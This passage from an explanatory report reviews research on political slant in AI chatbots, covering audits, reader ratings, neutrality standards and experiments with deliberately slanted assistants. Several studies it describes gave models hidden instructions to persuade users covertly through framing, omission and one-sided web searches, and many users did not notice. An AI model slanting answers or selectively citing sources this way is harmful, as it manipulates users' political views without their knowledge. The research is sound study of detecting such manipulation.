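The study's distance measure is also a problem, because it coded each party's position as +2, +1, −1 or −2, never 0. A perfectly balanced text scores 0, so it is at least one point away from every party and closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever those positions are. GPT's closeness to the Social Democrats may therefore be weak evidence that it agrees with them. The researchers had also not finished checking the automatic coding against human judgment.

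Responses also varied within a single issue, which the averages don't show. On third legal gender, 12 of Grok's 77 responses supported the proposal, 25 were balanced, 37 opposed it and 3 were refusals, for an average of −0.46. Two users asking Grok for help on this issue could have received opposite arguments, depending on the kind of text they wanted.

### Findings that seem to disagree

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports a much harsher conclusion. Denmark's National Centre for AI in Society asked models to take positions on statements from questionnaires for election candidates, then placed the answers on two political dimensions. This method forces a model to take a position, whereas a request for a speech or an analysis leaves room for balance.

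The Danish test seems the better guide for someone who insists on knowing what the assistant thinks, and the Swedish test for someone who wants help with writing. Neither shows how assistants respond when a voter asks for a recommendation, but CITP's American audit found that ChatGPT almost never gave one outright.

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post analysis that did not rely on party positions, found that ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer to more than two dozen American political questions. Gemini presented both sides in over 90% of its answers, and even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. OpenAI's model therefore appeared highly partisan in this test but unusually balanced in the Swedish one. The tests differed in language, country, task and probably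 model version, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Neither result alone is a good basis for ranking assistants by neutrality.

The same lean can also move users in different directions. In a Financial Times analysis by Burn-Murdoch, chatbots discussed 61 topics with simulated users. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered conversations towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right, according to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*. A centre-left assistant would move most people slightly leftwards, but someone on the far left rightwards. Because the users were simulated, the analysis can't show how far real people would move.

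Test results can go out of date quickly. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a team led by MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions nearly every day and collected about 16 million answers. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the models were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with each candidate changed over time. An audit from one week in July might therefore have misrepresented how the models answered in October.

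*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an overall score showing a small average slant can hide strong views on particular topics. A model that is far to the left on climate and far to the right on crime would look moderate, but its answers on both subjects would be slanted. Averages can hide people's views too, since some well-known studies have found that fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views. For a user with one question, the slant on that topic matters much more than the average.

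Some slants, such as a preference for the status quo, are neither left nor right. Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots policy dilemmas in two versions. In one example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

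Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time if it already existed and about 34% if it was new. Differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so comparing them would hardly reveal the problem. The size of the gap suggests that the chatbots gave great weight to a detail that many users wouldn't think to question, though some caution about change is reasonable because repealing a policy can itself cause problems.

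A lean towards existing policy helps whichever side wrote it. An auditor who mirrors only Democratic and Republican requests will miss this lean, and would also have to mirror requests about old and new policies to detect it. The result differs from the Swedish one, in which models readily wrote in favour of change. Perhaps models tend to support a proposal when asked to write text about it, but are more cautious when asked for advice.

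### Why users may see something different

Most auditors send prompts through an application programming interface (API), a connection for software developers, because it is faster and gives them more control than the public website or app. Bruinsma and colleagues did so through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The public website or app may add a hidden system prompt, safety filters, web search and memories of earlier conversations.

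These additions can change the results considerably. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The largest difference was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the chat interface. The test checks whether a model sides with the user both in a conflict and in a version of it with the moral roles reversed.

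When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to their API requests, the average gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They couldn't be certain that the two routes led to the same model. They also didn't measure political slant, so the size of the gap for political answers is unknown, but there is little reason to assume it is zero.

Researchers also cannot apply a standard correction for the difference between API and chat-window results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT in which a simulated user expressed delusions or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat window. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. When the researchers retested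 the same API model two months later, it behaved in the opposite way.

OpenAI's test left out web search, which is especially important for political questions. In September 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A test without search could not have detected these citations. However, citing such a site doesn't prove that an answer was slanted, and NewsGuard has an interest in the problem because it sells source ratings.

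An assistant can also reach users through another company's product. Anthropic notes that its standards of even-handedness don't apply to developers who use its API, and that these developers can configure Claude to reflect their own values. A campaign group could build a partisan chatbot on a model that scores very well on neutrality tests, and users might never learn what instructions the chatbot was given.

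## Neutrality as readers rate it

In many tests of AI answers, a grader model or a researcher decides what counts as balanced. Some researchers ask ordinary readers instead. In one large study, Americans thought nearly all models leaned left. In another, people on opposite sides of an issue mostly approved of the same balanced answers. Both results need careful interpretation, because readers' ratings of fairness and bias are hard to separate from whether they like an answer.

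### Two answers side by side

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford published a study of how readers perceive 24 models from eight companies. In the study, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers on 30 political topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. The participants compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

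Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, raters thought nearly every model's answer leaned left. They saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, where zero means no slant and negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats. Raters saw that slant in its answers on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and raters saw no slant in its answers on 21 topics.

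The hostile media effect could explain why Republicans saw a slant against their own side, but not why Democrats saw one in their own favour. Democrats saw less slant than Republicans did. When the researchers repeated the study on models released by late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*. Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, now seemed the most left-leaning.

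An answer can also seem slanted because it follows the evidence. Tariffs were one of the 30 topics. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique of a similar test, objects to treating scepticism about tariffs as left-wing when there is ample evidence that tariffs do harm. But most of the questions depended heavily on values. On the death penalty, one Alibaba model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated this answer as left-leaning, and better facts probably would not have changed their minds.

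### What an instruction to be neutral changed

Westwood and colleagues also instructed models to be neutral. Readers thought the resulting answers were less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them and consider using the model. Perceived slant fell mainly among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab.

The instruction affected both the tone and the content of answers, so the ratings can't show which of them made readers see less bias. Harrison reports that the neutral answers contained more words like "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". The content could also change, as when a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and said that there was no consensus. Researchers could test the effect of tone by adding words like "complex" to a one-sided answer and changing nothing else.

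### Why users may still think assistants are impartial

Readers see slant in nearly every model, but some regular users told CNTI that chatbots have no opinions. One reason for the difference is that the readers had two answers to compare, which makes omissions easier to spot. The researchers also asked directly about bias, so the readers were looking for it. Someone who asks an assistant about a ballot measure usually wants to understand the measure and has no second answer to compare.

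A model's average rating can be left-leaning even if many raters see no slant, as long as most of the others see it leaning left. Many users could therefore regard an assistant as impartial even though its average rating is clearly left-leaning.

Westwood told Schaul that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral. The study shows that readers can recognise slant in favour of their own side when asked to look for it.

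### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that both sides of an issue approve of as much as possible and about equally. They call this standard *maximum equal approval*. It rules out answers that avoid slant but are useless, such as a refusal that may favour neither party but doesn't help anyone understand the issue.

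Let *s₁(y)* and *s₂(y)* be the average approval that the two sides give to an answer *y*. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier*, *P*, if no other possible answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer, *y\**, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

*y\** = arg min over *y* in *P* of |*s₁(y)* − *s₂(y)*|

The order of the two steps matters. The first step removes any answer that could be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. The second step then checks the remaining answers for equality.

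Researchers could also measure the gap as a ratio, or instead choose the answer whose lower score is highest. In theory, all three methods select the same answer. Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls, so if the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favour each side, exactly one answer on it gets equal approval from both. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers, so the methods could select different ones.

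Stray and colleagues base their standard on an idea from research on conflict mediation, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They rejected a definition under which a neutral assistant would never change anyone's political views, because such an assistant would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

### The PARETO study

To test the standard, Stray and colleagues chose 20 contested American issues and used a common survey question to define the two sides of each. They took ten prompts per issue from Reddit, nearly all of them real posts, lightly edited. Some prompts were neutral and others were loaded, such as "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

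Each prompt received eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer arguing for each side and one balanced answer, which gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and ended without choosing between them. The target length for every answer was about 150 words.

The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The main measure was agreement with "I approve of this AI response", converted to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average reader was a little short of "agree" (0.75), not that 68% of people approved.

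The first two columns below give average approval over all 20 issues. The last two give the share of issues on which the answer was on the frontier and the share on which it came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT, balanced** | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| **Claude, default** | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
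| **Gemini, default** | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| **GPT, default** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| **Llama, default** | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| **Grok, default** | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| **GPT, conservative case** | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| **GPT, liberal case** | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

### Why Grok's equal scores don't make it neutral

Stray and colleagues apply the standard to each issue separately, but the averages can illustrate it if we treat them as scores for a single issue. Grok's answer has a gap of 0.01, the same as the balanced response. But the balanced response scores 0.08 higher with both sides, so Grok's answer is not on the frontier and fails the standard whatever its gap. Gemini's and Llama's answers are not on the frontier either, because Claude's scores at least as high with both sides.

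GPT's default response stays on the frontier despite its liberal lean, since no other answer gets both at least 0.60 from conservatives and at least 0.72 from liberals. Claude's default and the two one-sided cases also stay on the frontier. The balanced response wins because its gap is only 0.01, while the gaps of these four answers range from 0.06 to 0.28.

Equal approval from liberals and conservatives is not enough to make an assistant neutral, because a company could achieve it with answers that both groups dislike. Conservatives approved of GPT's and Grok's default answers about equally, at 0.60, while liberals clearly preferred GPT's. Replacing GPT's answers with Grok's would shrink the gap in approval between the two groups from 0.12 to 0.01, but only because liberals would be less satisfied.

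Grok's ratings also varied widely between issues, which its average doesn't show. Its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. A newer version, Grok 4.3, took only the right-leaning position on trans rights in the Washington Post's test, although it leaned left more often overall, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The other four models' defaults were more popular with liberals on average, but most defaults were more popular with conservatives on school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech.

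The comparison isn't entirely fair to the default responses. GPT wrote all the balanced responses, working from detailed instructions and two finished one-sided essays. Grok might have done as well with the same help. The winning answer was the best of only eight, and an untested one might please both sides more. Average approval from either side rarely exceeded 0.70, so there seems to be room for improvement.

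### What balance costs

People most liked answers that argued for their own side, but balanced answers scored only slightly lower, by less than 10%. Among conservatives, average approval was 0.74 for answers on their side and 0.68 for balanced ones. Among liberals, it was 0.75 and 0.69.

Approval from both sides was much harder to win on some issues. The balanced response lost 26% of conservatives' approval on abortion and 14% of liberals' approval on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to readers who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin", after reading a balanced response about school vouchers.

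Hall reports that in the earlier study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, even those that leaned towards their own party. This seems to contradict the PARETO results, in which people liked their own side's case best. The difference may be because the earlier study used readers' own ratings to decide which answers were slanted. If readers are less likely to call an answer slanted when they like it, the "unslanted" group will contain many answers that were put there because readers liked them. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers would be one-sided, so their results are probably the better guide to how partisans react.

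Even so, users could penalize balance more in real use. Participants read an answer to a stranger's question and had no competing assistant to switch to. A user who asks their own loaded question might be less patient with the other side's case. In the PARETO study, approval was lower when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged.

### One judgment behind several ratings

Participants in the PARETO study rated each answer on five statements: that it summarised the issue well, that they approved of it, that it was fair, that it included their view, and that it was "biased against my view". Two other statements covered trust in the AI and willingness to use it again. With the bias scores reversed, all seven ratings were positively correlated, mostly strongly.

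Earlier research on news similarly found that readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness, objectivity and honesty mostly reflect a *single factor*, meaning that one underlying score predicts much of how a person answers all the questions. Stray and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that they measured something stable. But it also makes it hard to tell whether readers think an answer is neutral, since people who call an answer fair or unbiased may largely mean that they approve of it.

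The correlations alone don't prove this, because readers could judge fairness and quality separately, and the fairer answers might also be better. One-sided answers are a better test because they argue one side well but are deliberately unfair to the other. If readers judged fairness separately from approval, they should have rated the balanced response much fairer than an essay that argued only their own side. But agreement that the answer was fair was up to 2% higher for the essay.

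The written comments suggest the same. Stray and colleagues used a model to sort them by the reasons people gave. Among comments from people who liked a one-sided response, 14% praised its balance. Among comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced response, 45% complained that it was one-sided, although both sides had paragraphs of equal length. Only 4% of ratings of balanced responses were that low, so this second group was small.

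Of the comments from people who liked a balanced response, 66% praised the balance. People seem able to recognise balance but less bothered by its absence when the answer favours them.

The wording of the bias statement also limits what the ratings can show. A conservative who reads a purely conservative essay can honestly deny that it is "biased against my view". Readers were not asked to rate whether the answer favoured a side, so the ratings do not measure perceived neutrality directly. Westwood and colleagues did ask about the direction of bias, and many Democrats said that answers leaned towards Democrats. Ratings of slant can therefore reflect more than whether readers approve of an answer, if the question is specific enough.

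This matters for companies that learn from their users' reactions. Westwood and colleagues told Fox Business that a "like" doesn't show whether slant influenced it. Asking users whether an answer was fair may not tell companies much more. In the experiments where people called agreeable chatbots unbiased, some may likewise have meant only that they liked the conversation.

### When both sides approve of an error

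A critic could object that approval isn't the same as neutrality or truth. Suppose an answer about rent caps claims that the city will build thousands of cheap flats next year whether or not it adopts the caps. Tenants and landlords might both welcome this and have little reason to check it, so the answer could get high and equal approval even if the claim were false. Conversely, one side may reject a fair answer, as many conservatives seem to have done on abortion.

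Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also argue that most real controversies mix the two. More ambitiously, they hypothesize that each side will check the other. People would object to their opponents' misleading arguments, which would lower approval and move the neutral point away from the misleading side. They cite research in which political motives improved crowdsourced fact-checking, but say the hypothesis still needs testing.

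The reply is plausible for errors that help one side. A landlord, for example, has good reason to challenge an exaggerated claim about evictions. But the reply doesn't cover errors that suit both sides or that no ordinary reader would notice, so high approval is better evidence that an answer treats the sides acceptably than that it is true.

The standard does handle some absurd cases better than a rule of equal space. Hall recounts that in February 2024, Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society. That answer treated both options equally, but almost nobody in any party would approve of it, so it would be far from the frontier.

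A side can also shift the neutral point by being hard to please. If conservatives distrusted every AI answer, for example, answers would have to lean conservative to win equal approval from both sides. This didn't happen in the PARETO study, where the two sides liked the balanced response almost equally, but it could happen in another country or if attitudes to AI became more partisan.

Others may object that treating both sides equally is unfair when one has much more power. Stray and colleagues answer that their standard gives a small group's approval as much weight as a large group's. They add that favouring the weaker side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. They accept that some positions, such as incitement to violence, may not deserve representation. Their standard also requires someone to decide what the sides are. The researchers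 assumed two for each issue, which leaves out anyone whose view lies between or outside them.

### Counting viewpoints

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many viewpoints an answer represents. It draws on *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which calls a model "Overton pluralistic" if it presents the whole range of reasonable responses. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate.

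The researchers had 1,208 Americans each write their views on three questions from a pool of 60, some political and others about subjects such as religion and family. Participants also voted on other people's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group people who thought alike. Participants also read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective. An answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

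For each question, coverage is the number of viewpoints covered divided by the number found. The *OvertonScore* is a model's average coverage over all the questions:

OvertonScore = (1/*n*) × Σ (viewpoints covered on question *i* / viewpoints found on question *i*)

On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only supporters of stricter laws, who made up about 61% of participants, and people with one mixed position, who made up about 5%. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version of the score, which counts people instead of viewpoints, is about 0.66. The weighted version penalizes an answer less for omitting rare opinions, but an answer can score well by representing only the majority.

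The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below 0.52, the score of a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. An answer can include a view and still score low, because a group with an average rating of 3.9 counts as unrepresented and people who share a view can disagree about whether an answer expresses it.

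A model can represent many viewpoints and still seem slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores for viewpoint coverage with Westwood and colleagues' scores for perceived slant, using seven models and 15 shared questions. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions, yet it ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study. A bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views, so the two goals may conflict. But a correlation of this size among only seven models could easily be due to chance.

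The choice of questions also had a large effect. DeepSeek V3 had the best score on the full set of 60 but the worst on the 15 political questions. A company could therefore call the same model the most or the least pluralistic of the eight, depending on which questions it reported.

Maximum equal approval and the OvertonScore can favour different answers. A response with one paragraph for each side of the gun debate might please both sides but leave out several of the six viewpoints. Adding them would raise the OvertonScore, but Stray and colleagues point out that it could also make the answer harder to read and lower some groups' approval. The two measures may also share a weakness. In the PARETO data, ratings of "includes my view" rose and fell with approval, so people may say an answer represents them partly because they like it.

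### Whether a model can stand in for readers

Surveys on this scale are expensive, so researchers would like a model to predict the ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each participant's written opinion and some of their ratings of other answers, then asked it to predict how well a new answer would represent them. Gemini's predictions ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.88. But it was little better at predicting individual ratings than the average of the participant's ratings of the other seven answers. Gemini's average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for that average.

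Predicting whether readers will see slant seems even harder. Hall reports that models' judgments of political bias often differ from those of American readers, and argues that companies shouldn't rely on their own models to grade their neutrality. Westwood and colleagues found that models could, when instructed, write answers that seemed more neutral, but couldn't judge bias as the human raters did.

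## Whether users notice slant in conversation

Readers can recognise slant when researchers show them two answers side by side, but users don't get that comparison in an ordinary conversation. To test whether users notice slant in conversation, researchers have given some users deliberately slanted assistants. In one experiment, about half of the people who talked to a strongly partisan chatbot said afterwards that it was biased. In another, the slant was subtler and lasted eight weeks, and users rated the slanted assistant only slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

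### Hits, false alarms and direction

Users who track slant well flag the assistants that lean, don't flag the even-handed ones, and know which side a leaning assistant favours. A *hit* occurs when a user calls a slanted assistant biased, and a *false alarm* occurs when a user calls an even-handed one biased. Hit rates alone don't distinguish perceptive users from cynical ones, because someone who assumes every assistant is biased will have a perfect hit rate even without reading the answers. The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate shows how much users have picked up from the conversation.

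Studies need to test separately whether users can tell which way an answer is slanted. Suppose a tenant organiser reads an answer about rent caps that favours tenants but thinks it favours landlords. A survey that asks only whether the answer was biased would count this as a correct detection. But an organiser who then corrects for the imagined bias will end up further from a fair view than one who noticed nothing.

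### Partisan chatbots that half of users caught

The clearest figures come from *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned each of 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans in the US a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5.

In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure political topics, such as zoning for blocks of flats or covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans. They had to send at least three messages in each conversation, and sent five on average.

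To create the slanted versions, the researchers attached a hidden instruction to every message. It directed the model to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" or a "radical right US Republican", to support particular topics or spending, and to avoid words such as "liberal" and "conservative". The researchers had also considered "far right", but found that "radical" hid the bias better.

The slant changed what people decided. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. In the topic task, participants shifted significantly towards the model's side in five of eight comparisons with the neutral version. In the other three, they may have had little room to shift further in that direction.

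At the end, participants said whether the AI models they had used were "biased in any way". Fisher and colleagues report a hit rate of 54% but no false alarm rate. The counts in their appendix imply a false alarm rate of about 15%.

| | Called it biased | Did not call it biased |
|---|---|---|
| **Slanted version (188 people)** | 101 (54%) | 87 (46%) |
| **Neutral version (111 people)** | 17 (15%) | 94 (85%) |

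Participants clearly noticed something, since they flagged the slanted versions more than three times as often as the neutral one. But a user's failure to notice bias was weak evidence that there was none. Suppose half of all assistants were slanted and these rates applied to them. Among users who noticed nothing, 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.85), or about 35%, would still be talking to a slanted assistant, compared with 50% of all users.

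False alarms make up a larger share of reports when slanted assistants are rare. If one in ten assistants were slanted, about 72% of the users who reported slant would be talking about an even-handed assistant.

The 54% figure may overstate or understate how well users notice slant. The question prompted people to consider bias, which a real assistant never does, and the four possible answers had no neutral option. "Biased in any way" could also cover race or sex, and nobody had to say which party the model favoured. On the two topics chosen because liberals usually support them, the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, so some of the 17 false alarms may have been correct.

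Democrats and Republicans had the same hit rate. But each party's rate combines people whose chatbot took their side with people whose chatbot opposed them, so it can't show whether users noticed hostile slant more often than friendly slant. The experiments with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots suggest that they would.

### Why the other half missed it

One published conversation shows how easy the slant was to miss. A Republican asked the conservative version about zoning for blocks of flats and soon decided it sounded like a good idea. The model agreed that such zoning can help renters, then mentioned overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. When the participant suggested that expensive flats might not cause such problems, the model replied that they could still bring traffic and change the character of a neighbourhood. The participant thanked it for making "some great points"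 and withdrew their support.

A fair answer could have included all of those objections. The answers were slanted because the model kept returning to the objections whenever the participant found something to like. Someone judging one reply at a time would not have seen this pattern.

Watching for manipulative language would not have helped users much either. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, and the three versions didn't differ significantly in their use of them, although the result was close to significant. All three, including the neutral one, often appealed to values or authority, oversimplified consequences and repeated themselves. They differed much more clearly in framing, meaning which aspects of the subject they stressed. The conservative version emphasized safe streets and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized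 a more equitable society.

The way people used the chatbot probably made framing harder to spot. In the topic task, about 81% of first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion. Someone who has just learned that covenant marriage exists does not know which arguments a fair account of it would include.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old. A current model could presumably follow the same instruction more subtly, so fewer users would notice the slant, but users also have more experience with chatbots now, which might help them notice it. The 54% figure is therefore better evidence that many people can miss a strong slant than of how many would miss one today.

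### Whether noticing the slant reduced its influence

Fisher and colleagues found no significant sign that people who noticed the bias were influenced less. This finding is weaker than it sounds because researchers can assign people to a slanted chatbot but can't assign them to notice the slant, and the people who notice may differ in other ways. For example, Republicans who judged their version of the chatbot correctly were five years younger on average than those who didn't.

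A more serious problem is that the researchers scored each change of opinion on a scale from more liberal to more conservative, but used a single term in their statistical model for noticing the slant. Suppose a slanted chatbot moves users two points towards its side if they don't notice the slant, but only one point if they do. Those who notice would end up one point more conservative than the others after using the liberal version, and one point more liberal after using the conservative version. A single term averages these differences to near zero, even though noticing has halved the influence. The same objection applies to the paper's more hopeful result about people who know more about AI.

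This problem applies less to the liberal topics, because only the conservative version had a significant effect on them. Noticing the slant made no significant difference there either, but the groups were small, and the researchers say they may have lacked the statistical power to detect a difference.

People can notice bias and still be influenced, as they were by the disagreeable chatbots that Rathje and colleagues tested. Those chatbots might have had more influence on people who hadn't noticed the bias, though, and a warning about ChatGPT's bias did make it less persuasive. Noticing slant probably reduces an argument's influence without eliminating it.

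### Eight weeks with a quieter slant

In the basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues tested whether people noticed slant in conditions much closer to ordinary use. The hidden instruction limited the assistant to one or two sentences of argument per conversation. After eight weeks, participants rated how much they agreed that the platform "felt biased" and that it seemed to be trying to persuade them. A separate group had a single, openly persuasive chat and rated it on the same statements. The table compares each version with a control group.

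| | Covert version, eight weeks | One openly persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Rise in perceived bias** | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |
| **Rise in perceived persuasive intent** | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| **Change in attitudes** | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| **Chance of a higher bias rating than a control user's** | 53% | 82% |

The last row is a conversion that makes the first row easier to picture. Take one random user of the slanted assistant and one random user from the control group. If ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the chance that the first person gives the higher bias rating is

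P = Φ(*d* / √2)

where *d* is the difference between the groups in SD and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For the covert version, Φ(0.12 / 1.41) is about 0.53. For the open chat, Φ(1.28 / 1.41) is about 0.82. A result of 50% would mean that the ratings contained no information about which assistant a person had used, so the covert version's 53% is very close to useless. On a similar assumption, the hit and false alarm rates for the partisan versions of GPT-3.5 work out at a little under 80%. These figures are approximate because ratings on a five-point scale aren't really normal and two people will often give the same one.

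The design partly explains the contrast between the two columns. People rated the open chat right after a conversation devoted to basic income, and their control group had just chatted about autumn, a subject that leaves little room for bias. Users of the covert version were rating eight weeks of past conversations on topics ranging from work to recipes.

The open chat moved opinions about ten times as far as the covert version did, and also seemed about ten times as biased. Arguing covertly therefore doesn't seem to have produced more influence for the same amount of suspicion. But the covert version's effect on attitudes is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, since the margin of error runs from about zero to twice the estimate.

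Several features of the experiment should have made the slant easier to notice. The consent form mentioned that participants might see persuasive information. When participants already had a view, the assistant argued against it, and people seem to notice opposition more readily than support. An assistant that quietly reinforced its users' views might have raised even less suspicion. The participants were also more politically engaged and more Democratic than registered voters in general, though it is hard to say whether that made them more alert.

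### Why trust hardly changed

Users trusted the platform about as much with the covertly slanted assistant as without it. Trust was 0.026 SD higher with the slanted assistant, a difference well within chance. Users also sent about as many messages. They were slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each, so some may have sensed that something was wrong or found the remarks about basic income tiresome.

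The trust question was about the platform as a whole, so this result doesn't show that users' trust was poorly calibrated. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. A user who trusted it to plan a trip or explain a spreadsheet had no reason to stop trusting it for those tasks. Calibrated trust would have fallen for questions about basic income and stayed about the same for everything else, and a general question about trust can't detect such a narrow change.

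### What a group can reveal and one user can't

The covert version raised the average rating of perceived bias by 0.12 points on the five-point scale, a statistically significant effect. An increase of that size would occur if about one user in eight rated the assistant one point higher and everyone else gave the same rating as before. The effect was almost impossible to see in individual ratings, because many people in the control group also thought the assistant was a little biased.

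Averaging over many people makes such a small shift visible, but a single user has only one rating. A researcher would need roughly 1,100 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 SD, and Velez and colleagues had 2,052 ratings in total.

Many users also had no slant to notice. For only 44% of the treated group did a classifier judge that the assistant had argued its assigned side in at least one conversation. The other 56% had in effect used an ordinary assistant, so if they called it unbiased, they were describing its answers correctly even though it had been instructed to take a side.

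Detection was weak partly because some users never encountered the argument, but it was also weak among those who did. Among people who completed the final survey, the instruction raised the share who encountered the argument by 51 percentage points. If these additional people account for the entire rise in perceived bias, their ratings rose by about 0.12 / 0.51, or 0.24 SD. By the same conversion as before, one of them would give a higher rating than a control user about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

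The argument was also easy to overlook. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

Neither experiment included a question about which side the assistant favoured, so researchers have largely not tested whether people can identify the direction of a slant during an ordinary conversation.

### Omission and unfamiliar history

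Even a careful reader can't detect some slants, because the evidence for them isn't in the answer. Velez and colleagues gave an assistant such a slant in their side experiment on social media. In a hidden instruction, they told it to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. They also told it to phrase its web searches to find evidence of benefits, and to cite the sources that supported them.

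A participant who opened every link could have found that the sources were real and said what the assistant claimed. This would have made them more confident in the assistant without revealing that it had avoided looking for contrary studies. After these conversations, people agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 SD compared with users of a balanced version, and the difference was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. The one-sided selection of research seems to have affected both their opinion of social media and their idea of what researchers think.

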